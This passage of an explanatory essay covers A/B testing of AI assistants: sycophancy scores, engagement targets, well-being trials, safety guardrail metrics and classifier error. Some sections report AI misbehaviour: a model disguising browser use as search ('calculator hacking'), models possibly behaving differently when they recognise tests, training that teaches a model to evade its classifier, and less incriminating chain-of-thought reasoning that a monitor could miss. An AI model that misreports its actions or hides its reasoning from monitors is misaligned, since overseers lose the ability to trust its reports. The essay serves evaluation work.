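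OpenAI published such a measurement in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model (lower is better).

OpenAI also sampled answers at random from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common with the new model among free users and 75 percent less common among paid users. OpenAI lacked this comparison in April. The results show that a company can count sycophantic answers in each arm of an ordinary test.

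The card reports only relative changes, without sample sizes or confidence intervals. A 69 percent fall could mean a drop from 10 percent of answers to 3.1 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.31 percent. OpenAI had also trained the model to lower a sycophancy score. If the live test used a similar scoring method, the measured improvement may be larger than users would notice.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable live figure for sycophancy since. Its later tests put more emphasis on related problems. The GPT-5.2 system card, for example, has scores for mental health and emotional reliance. The safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover mental health, hallucinations and deception, but none has "sycophancy" in its heading.

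*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to estimate how common a behavior will be before any user sees the new model. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After launch, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

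OpenAI simulated the deployment of GPT-5.4 Thinking before release and forecast that 10.6 answers per 100,000 would have problems related to emotional reliance, slightly fewer than the 12.6 measured for the previous model. The actual rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast. Most of the method's errors were smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across several launches, and says the company has already used the method to inform release decisions.

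The rise from 12.6 to 32.1 is weaker evidence about the model than GPT-5's sycophancy results, because it compares different time periods instead of randomly assigned groups. Rates of misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Users may have brought different problems, or OpenAI may have changed the model's standing instructions.

### The goal of 5 percent more daily users

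Many users complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was cold. One wrote to Altman on Reddit that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success." Those bonds would probably also have counted as success in an A/B test judged by return visits. Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by year's end.

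If 30 percent of an assistant's users are active on a given day, a 5 percent increase raises the share to 31.5 percent. A single model could plausibly do that. The best version of Meta's character chatbot raised breadth, a similar measure, by 8.8 percent, though in a very different product. The goal therefore gave OpenAI a strong reason to ship a candidate like HH. Months earlier, the company had said that time spent was a poor measure of success and that return visits were a better one.

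In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a memo quoted by Schechner and colleagues. They report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals. The company said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances that feedback with expert review and safety testing. Outsiders can't check how much weight OpenAI gives to each of the three.

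OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. This figure is a poor estimate of how many people like a flattering assistant, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and newer models offered a "friendly" style. Some remaining users tried to build their own copies before the deadline.

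## Whether more use leaves users better off

A company that chooses versions by return visits assumes that people who use an assistant more are better off. The people who still used GPT-4o every day shortly before it was retired clearly wanted to, but we can't tell from their visits whether it was good for them. The best way to test the assumption is to randomly vary people's access to an assistant, or which one they use, and then measure how they are doing. Researchers have run several such trials and found little support for the assumption, although most of the harms they detected were small.

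### Taking the assistant away

The most direct evidence about ordinary assistants comes from an experiment in which researchers paid people to stop using them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 people to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common assistants, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

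Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). This p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be almost twice as large or close to zero. An effect of 0.10 would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also interacted with people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. Mood, broader well-being and time spent working didn't change significantly.

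Some participants asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. An assistant that answers these questions perfectly will have a high task success rate, but it also gives users less reason to call a relative.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who avoided AI for two weeks received $80, while those who avoided it for one day received $5.71. Some may therefore have reported the improvement they thought the researchers expected. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group, though estimates that corrected for this were similar. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may benefit most from using it.

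Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.016) among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The 14-day group still reported using AI less, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

People who had spent more time per day with AI didn't benefit more from stopping (p = 0.97), but people who had had their accounts for longer did. This is a particular problem for engagement metrics, because daily use didn't identify the people whose loneliness AI was affecting most. The trial also can't show what happens when use changes by only a few percent, as it usually does in an A/B test.

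### Changing how the assistant behaves

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of an assistant, much as an A/B test does, and measured well-being among other outcomes. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five variants of a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations so that some variants sought a relationship with the user, for example through humor, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, while others were cold and formal. The table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding variants.

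| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found it (0–100) | +7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How helpful people found it (0–100) | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Desire for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations | −0.02 to 0.10 |

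Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and the two diverged during the month. People found the relationship-seeking variants more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended, the main measure of wanting, grew in every condition and grew faster with the relationship-seeking variants. About 23 percent of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. The researchers would expect one more person to show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking variant instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

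A one-week A/B test would have measured the appeal of these variants while it was still strong. Engagement ratings were highest for a moderately relationship-seeking variant, so a company that used them as its decision metric would probably have shipped it. Users' emotional and social health would have been about the same whether or not it did. The trial is weaker evidence about return visits, because participants talked to the AI on a fixed schedule rather than when they chose to.

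Flattery did clearer harm in the three-week experiment with 1,364 people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one (0.20 standard deviations), though both groups spent about as much time with other people. A company choosing between these chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

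*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine arms, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4, so the product's design changed how much people used it.

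Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, after adjustment for their initial loneliness (coefficient 0.03 on a four-point scale). They also socialized less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10), all with p < 0.0001. Although the trial was randomized, it did not assign daily time at random, so these results are observational.

At equal amounts of use, people in the trial with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But voice also increased use, so people who spent equal time in different arms may have differed from the start. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that the season could explain the slight fall in loneliness across all arms.

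### Evidence of benefits

Some experiments do find that chatbots help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The evidence is stronger for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment such as cognitive behavioral therapy. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that these chatbots reduced symptoms in the short term, although the effects vary between studies.

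Other trials of AI companionship found no such relief. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Each day for two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9 percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness compared with playing word games, though users reported more desire to connect with others during the first two weeks.

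The well-being trials show that a company can't infer social or emotional benefits from how much people use its product. But they can't establish that assistants do more harm than good overall, because people can benefit in ways other than feeling less lonely. Someone who finishes a tax return in an hour instead of a weekend is better off even if they are no less lonely, and most use of general assistants is closer to this than to companionship.

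### Why heavy users can fare worse without being harmed

Surveys often find that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier, but this could be because lonely people use chatbots more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and use has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others are heavy users, then 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 lighter users (12%).

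| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Light users | 100 | 720 | 12% |

Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely as other users, even though the chatbot has harmed nobody. If it had ended loneliness for a quarter of the lonely heavy users, 42 percent of heavy users would still be lonely, and the chatbot would still look harmful.

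OpenAI's survey of its users can't settle whether more use leaves them better off. The survey, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,743 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with 2,333 randomly selected voice users. All had chosen to answer a pop-up, which may have skewed the results. The two groups' answers were broadly similar. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Most of the 11 questions were about how people saw ChatGPT rather than how well they were doing.

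*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. More intense use was associated with higher well-being (0.27, confidence interval 0.19 to 0.35). People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others with the same intensity of use (−0.48, confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The intensity scale also measured people's pride in using chatbots, so it partly reflected how much they liked chatbots. The positive association between intensity and well-being disappeared in an analysis based on users' chat histories.

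In the preprint behind Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), more intense use was associated with higher well-being on average, and the association was stronger among people with smaller social networks. Only companionship use was associated with lower well-being, and the researchers acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek it. The Stanford HAI article contradicts these figures by reporting that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being.

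Following people over time helps show whether use affects well-being, but it doesn't settle the question. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct association with later well-being (−0.03, p = 0.51). It had a small indirect association (−0.03, p = 0.025), because intense users tended to stay intense, and intense use at follow-up went with lower well-being. But the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which affected the other.

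The answer can also depend on how researchers measure loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four countries. When researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected people felt.

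A company could learn more by changing use at random without changing the model. For example, it could send break reminders to a random half of users and compare the two groups:

effect of one minute less per day = difference in well-being ÷ difference in daily minutes

If the reminders cut average use from 25 minutes to 20 and raise well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, the estimated benefit is 0.004 standard deviations per minute of reduced use. This estimate applies to the people whose use the reminders changed, and it assumes that the reminders affect well-being only by reducing use. That assumption would be false if people found the reminders annoying or comforting.

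### Whether people become addicted

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that existing studies don't show that people form true psychological attachments or behavioral addictions to chatbots. The reviewers, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions of attachment and addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*). A person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and is upset by separation. Addiction involves losing control, neglecting other priorities, or continuing despite harm.

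By these definitions, the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured is only one sign of attachment, and wanting something more while liking it less isn't enough to count as an addiction. The review doesn't show that such harms are absent. It didn't pool the studies' results, its list of studies isn't exhaustive, and the reviewers had lost the logs of their original search. It also covers only work from 2010 to 2025, so it leaves out the deactivation trial.

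For a launch decision, whether users can be diagnosed as addicted matters less than whether the new version harms them. A version that makes a million people slightly less satisfied with their friends does harm even if none of them is addicted.

### Adding well-being to an A/B test

A company could survey a paid panel of users, split at random between the two versions, about loneliness, mood and satisfaction with their social lives before the test and again a month later. The first survey makes the test much more sensitive, because people who are lonely at the start tend to be lonely at the end. The number of people needed in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect is about

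16 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If r is 0.8, the first survey cuts the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.05 from 6,400 per arm to about 2,300. Kirk and colleagues got a margin of error of 0.05 for emotional health with about 2,000 participants in total, so a large AI company could easily run a study of the size needed.

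Well-being would usually work better as a guardrail than as the decision metric, because most new versions will change it too little to identify a winner. The guardrail's margin would be perhaps 0.05 standard deviations.

Some effects take longer than a month to appear. In the deactivation trial, the gap in daily social interactions widened over the two weeks, and the increase in participants' sense of competence and autonomy became significant only at the later follow-up. A company could therefore keep a holdback group on the old version for six months, then survey both that group and one that received every update. Both groups would need urgent safety fixes. The surveys should ask about other companies' assistants, because people who dislike the old version may use those instead.

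An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a version lowers well-being by 0.5 standard deviations for 2 percent of users and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by 0.01 standard deviations. Without a baseline survey, detecting that fall would take about 160,000 users per arm. Detecting the effect within the vulnerable group would take about 64 of its members per arm, which would mean screening about 3,200 randomly chosen users per arm to find them.

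It is hard to know which groups to examine, because the evidence doesn't single out either of the two obvious candidates. Heavy daily users gained no more than others from giving up AI, and the flattery experiments found no greater effects among people with weaker social ties. The team should use the first survey to define a few groups before seeing any results, because testing many groups would turn up false effects by chance. Acute crises are too rare to study in a panel of this size and need separate monitoring.

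### Whether companies should judge what is good for users

Some users will reasonably object to a company judging whether its product leaves them better off. Adults decide for themselves what to read, drink and watch, and someone who finds comfort in a chatbot knows more about their own life than a company can learn from an eight-question loneliness scale. If a metric counts time with other people as a benefit, a version that suits people who are happy alone would score worse. Users also have reason to distrust the company's judgment, since it profits from use and may choose a definition of well-being that its product already meets.

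One reply is that a company can't avoid making a judgment, because shipping the version with the most return visits means deciding that return visits are what matters. A company that follows its users' wishes may also be following wishes its own product created. In the UK trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model increased people's desire for AI companionship.

In the flattery experiments, most people chose the flattering chatbot, so the researchers doubt that letting users choose between personalities is enough, even though it seems to respect their autonomy. Their evidence doesn't fully answer the autonomy objection, because participants chose after three short exchanges with each chatbot and weren't told about the possible effects on their social lives. Some might have accepted a small loss of satisfaction in return for feeling understood.

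A company can avoid much of the conflict by letting users decide what counts as being better off. It can ask them weeks later whether they spent more time with the assistant than they wanted to, or whether it helped with goals they had chosen. It can also use well-being results to choose the default version while still offering others. The case for overriding a user's preference is much stronger for children and people in a crisis.

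### Legal limits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

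Neither law prohibits a company from choosing a model because people come back to it more often. The EU ban could still apply to a model chosen this way if it manipulated people into staying, for example by making them feel guilty about saying goodbye, and serious harm was likely to result.

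## Guardrail metrics for safety

Surveys of users' well-being take a month or more and reach only a small panel. A company can find some harms sooner by checking the assistant's answers in each arm of an A/B test, and it can refuse to ship a version that gives too many bad answers. No team could read all the conversations, so most of these checks rely on classifiers, which are models that label conversations.

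### What to count in each arm

| Guardrail metric | How a team detects it | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that break the company's rules | A classifier checks each answer against the written policy | The new version may word harmful answers in ways the classifier doesn't recognize |
| Wrongful refusals | A grading model decides whether a refused request was harmless | A vague partial answer may not count as a refusal |
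| Sycophantic replies | A grading model looks for praise or agreement that the facts don't support | The grader may mistake kindness for flattery |
| Signs of emotional reliance | A classifier looks for attachment that displaces other relationships | A chattier version produces more text to flag |
| Poor answers to people in distress | One classifier finds the conversations and another grades the answers | A warmer version may lead more people to mention their distress |
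| User reports | Users press a button | People report only what they notice, and may forgive a version they like |

Refusals can be hard to detect. OpenAI trains its models to give a partial or high-level answer when a full one would be unsafe. If a model answers a harmless question about medication too vaguely to be useful, a classifier that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" won't count the answer as a refusal.

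User reports are often more useful as test cases than as a rate. OpenAI tests new models on conversations where users flagged a factual error. It checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each of the last two groups would include about 1.2 million people, and some people belong to more than one group.

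OpenAI warned that these estimates could change substantially as its methods improved. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized the company for not describing in detail how it identified the conversations or explaining why it left out problems such as substance abuse.

The figures describe users, so a higher rate in the new version's arm doesn't necessarily mean that version is harming people. Someone might tell a more patient assistant about suicidal thoughts that they would have hidden from a brusque one. So the team also needs to know how well each version responds to people who show these signs.

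### How classifier errors distort the comparison

Suppose p is the true share of users with a problem, s is the share of those users that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other users that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If p is 0.07 percent, s is 80 percent and f is 0.1 percent, the classifier flags about 56 people correctly and another 100 by mistake in an arm of 100,000. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table shows what the team would see with three candidates.

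| Version | True rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.070% | 80% | 0.10% | 0.156% |
| Candidate with more harm | 0.084% | 80% | 0.10% | 0.167% |
| Candidate with more false alarms | 0.070% | 80% | 0.12% | 0.176% |
| Candidate with more harm that is harder to recognize | 0.084% | 60% | 0.10% | 0.150% |

When the classifier makes the same errors in both arms, the measured difference has the right sign but is too small. The first candidate's 20 percent rise in harm appears as a rise of about 7 percent. The second candidate looks the worst of the three even though it does no more harm than the control. The third looks safer than the control, although its true harm rate is 20 percent higher.

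A grader's preferences can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench, a test of health advice that can reward longer answers, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6, but GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about a quarter shorter. After OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, GPT-5.6 Sol led 57.0 to 56.5.

Reviewers can remove most of the false alarms by reading flagged conversations from both arms without knowing which version wrote the answers. Missed cases are harder to find, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users from the control arm would contain only one or two. Reviewers can find more of them by reading the conversations that the classifier came closest to flagging. Human judgment is also imperfect, and clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

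### Why rare harms escape small tests

Even a perfect classifier can't make a small test sensitive to rare harms. The number of users needed in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change is about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ δ²

Here p is the current rate and δ is the change in it. For a rise from 0.07 to 0.084 percent, δ is 0.014 percentage points and n is about 570,000. With the imperfect classifier in the example, n would be about 2 million.

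| Rate in the control arm | Users per arm to detect a 20% rise | Users per arm to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 6,300 |
| 0.15% | 266,000 | 43,000 |
| 0.07% | 571,000 | 91,000 |
| 0.0035% | 11.4 million | 1.8 million |

In the last row, the team counts bad answers instead of people in distress. If the model mishandles 5 percent of its conversations with the 0.07 percent of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, it fails 0.0035 percent of all users. Detecting a 20 percent rise in these failures would take more than 11 million people in each arm.

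A test's ability to detect a change in a rare harm depends mainly on how many cases of that harm it records. Detecting a 20 percent rise takes about 400 cases in the control arm, regardless of how many users are needed to reach that number.

A test that finds no cases can also be misleading. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 3 ÷ n. For a one-week test with 100,000 users, that limit is 3 cases per 100,000 users, or 30,000 people a week in a service with a billion weekly users. If the classifier detects only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 60,000 people a week.

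### Testing before any user is exposed

A live test of ordinary size could miss severe harms, so a company needs blocking tests for them that a candidate version must pass before any user sees its answers. These tests can focus on situations where the harm would occur. For example, detecting a rise from 5 to 6 percent in mishandled conversations with people in distress takes about 7,600 such conversations for each version. A company with hundreds of thousands of users in distress can collect these conversations from past traffic and have both versions answer the same messages.

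The simulated deployments that OpenAI uses to forecast misbehavior work this way, but with a random sample of ordinary conversations, so they can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10 percent). They suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimated rate afterwards.

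Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, and a model that recognizes a test could behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked a separate model to tell tests from real use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the conversations in each traditional test set as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

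Live guardrails are still necessary because forecasts can be badly wrong. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. An A/B test with 100,000 answers per arm could easily detect a difference that large.

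A live test can also reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the blocking tests. To find them, reviewers can read a random sample of conversations from each arm without working from a list of known faults. They are likely to find a problem that affects 1 in 100 conversations, but not one that affects 1 in a million.

### The ethics of learning from live users

Measuring harm in a live test means letting some of it happen. If a candidate really raises the rate of signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.084 percent, about 80 more people in an arm of 570,000 users will show these signs. Those people haven't agreed to that particular risk, and someone in crisis may be unable to give meaningful consent.

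The best argument for live testing is that launching without it would expose everyone to the same unknown risk. The current version may also be harming people, in which case delaying a safer one would prolong that harm. But this argument fails if the company already has good evidence that the candidate is more dangerous. If a blocking test shows that the candidate gives worse advice to suicidal people, it is hard to justify testing it on live users to measure the harm more precisely.

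A company can reduce the risk by starting with a very small share of users and keeping minors and people with recent signs of crisis on the current version. It can also pause the test after one confirmed severe case that the new version may have contributed to, without waiting for a statistically significant difference. Some pauses will be false alarms, since severe cases can occur with any version, but a delay of a few days usually does much less harm than a death.

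If a company leaves vulnerable people out of the test, they might first use the new version at launch, when nobody knows how it affects them. The company should therefore add them in a later, closely monitored stage. Volunteers who try a model early can at least consent, but they are probably more enthusiastic and less vulnerable than the average user.

Monitoring also intrudes on privacy. For its deployment simulations, OpenAI uses conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. This respects users' choices but leaves out people who refuse, and they may use the assistant for more sensitive matters.

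### Why guardrails come in opposing pairs

A company that tracked only harmful answers would tend to choose versions that refuse too much, because an assistant that refused every request would never give a harmful answer. The company therefore needs a second guardrail for wrongful refusals.

Suppose an assistant gets 1 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The current version refuses 80 percent of the harmful requests and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. A candidate refuses 90 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The candidate gives 100 fewer harmful answers but wrongly refuses about 5,000 more requests, or 50 for each harmful answer prevented. Fifty wrongful refusals may be acceptable to prevent one answer that would help someone attack a hospital's computers, but not to prevent one crude joke.

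OpenAI accepted a trade-off between safety and usability when it released GPT-5.6. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on the Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards also interfere with harmless users, and it let people retry blocked requests with a less capable model.

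Other guardrails also need to be paired with a metric that catches the opposite error. A version can lower its sycophancy score by criticizing good work, or reduce signs of emotional reliance by being cold to lonely people. The team should set a separate limit for each guardrail, because a single combined error rate would give too much weight to whichever error is more common.

OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6. This is stronger evidence of progress than a fall in harmful answers alone. However, the test requests were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often the models give harmful answers or fail to help with legitimate requests in ordinary use.

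### Long conversations and vulnerable users

An average over all answers can make long conversations look safer than they are. If each answer independently has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a conversation with 5 answers has about a 5 percent chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 100 answers has about a 63 percent chance. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can fall short in long conversations, so the real risk there may be higher.

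OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Graders checked every answer, whereas OpenAI's standard tests check only the last one. The reported score is the share of answers that follow the rules, so a conversation in which 99 answers follow them and one encourages suicide would score 99 percent. A team could also track the share of conversations that contain at least one serious failure.

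Some dangers become clear only when a classifier analyzes several messages together. OpenAI has given ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognize these dangers. In internal testing on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. A test with user preference as its decision metric would probably have given no reason to add them.

Like average quality and well-being scores, an average rate of harmful answers can hide harm to a small group. For example, if 1 percent of users are vulnerable, and their rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent while everyone else's falls from 0.10 to 0.08 percent, the overall rate falls from 0.109 to 0.099 percent.

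Teams should therefore report safety results separately for groups they define in advance, as they would with well-being surveys. If they select people who show distress during the test, the new version may affect who is in the group. OpenAI has separate tests for users under 18, with stricter limits in areas such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. These tests show whether a model follows those limits in hard cases, but the company would still need to compare live results for teenagers and adults.

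### When developers train on a guardrail

A guardrail metric is most useful when developers haven't trained the model on it. If they use a classifier's score as a reward, the model may learn to avoid whatever the classifier detects while continuing to do harm in other ways.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 harmful answers per 100,000, and a classifier catches 80 of them. Training the assistant against the classifier eliminates 40 of those 80 and changes another 30 into a form the classifier misses. The guardrail metric then falls 88 percent, from 80 to 10, while the true number of harmful answers falls only 40 percent, from 100 to 60.

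OpenAI's work on mental health may have a milder form of this problem. The company uses the same written guides to teach its models and to track their performance. OpenAI reported three results for an update to GPT-5 in October 2025:

| Measure of poor answers on mental health | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on hard conversations | August version of GPT-5 | 89% (from 73% to 8% of answers) |
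| Estimate from live traffic | August version of GPT-5 | 65% |
| Ratings by clinicians on hard conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement, even though they compared the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already said handled mental health emergencies worse than the first release of GPT-5. The conversations and methods differed, so training on the guides may not explain the gap. The live estimate also compares two periods instead of two randomly assigned arms. But the results are still a good reason to trust the automated score less than the clinicians' ratings.

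Developers can keep some of their tests independent. To measure GPT-6 Astra's resistance to malicious prompts, OpenAI generated half of the prompts in each fixed test with a model that it hadn't used to create training data. It also built some tests after training had ended. Such tests stay independent only for a while, because a company that keeps choosing candidates by their scores will gradually favor candidates whose failures the tests miss.

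### Safety figures in OpenAI's 2026 system cards

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, contain two kinds of results that readers can easily confuse. Scores on "challenging prompts" come from conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, while forecasts from simulated deployments estimate how often a problem will occur in ordinary use.

A model can score better on challenging prompts even when its forecast rate of rule-breaking answers rises. On challenging prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.948, slightly better than GPT-5.5's 0.944. But using replayed ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI forecast that the share of answers breaking its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent, or by 200 per million answers. It also forecast that the share breaking its rules on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent.

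Past results give some reason to prefer forecasts from simulated deployment over those from challenging prompts. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content had changed by at least half from one model to the next. Simulated deployment predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, and challenging prompts did so in 7.

Either of the two changes forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. They were the only ones significant at the 10 percent level, and OpenAI didn't correct for the number of categories tested. The forecasts also leave out conversations with images.

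OpenAI judged the rise in sexual content acceptable because the absolute rate remained low. That may be right, but the card's discussion doesn't say how large a rise would have been unacceptable. If the company had set a non-inferiority margin before the test, readers could check whether the model stayed within it.

The newer system card, for GPT-6 Astra, includes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A classifier checked the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for serious misbehavior. OpenAI reports about 53 percent fewer flags than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop could reflect misbehavior that the classifier missed. Astra also did better on tests of its actions, such as whether it made unauthorized purchases, so missed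 cases are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

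## Response time, answer length and serving cost

A version that passes its safety checks may still be too slow or too expensive to ship. Longer answers often cause both problems, because they take more time and computing power to generate. Users also tend to vote for longer answers, so a company that chooses versions by user preference can end up with a slower, more expensive assistant that is no more useful.

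### How to measure the wait

Language models write one token at a time. Time to first token covers the delay before any text appears, and generation speed is the number of tokens per second after that:

total time = time to first token + output tokens ÷ generation speed

A model that starts after 1 second and writes 500 tokens at 80 tokens a second finishes in 7.25 seconds. If it writes 900 tokens, it finishes in 12.25 seconds, although the first word appears just as quickly. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. At the same speed, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would add 25 seconds to the time to first token, and the company also pays for those tokens.

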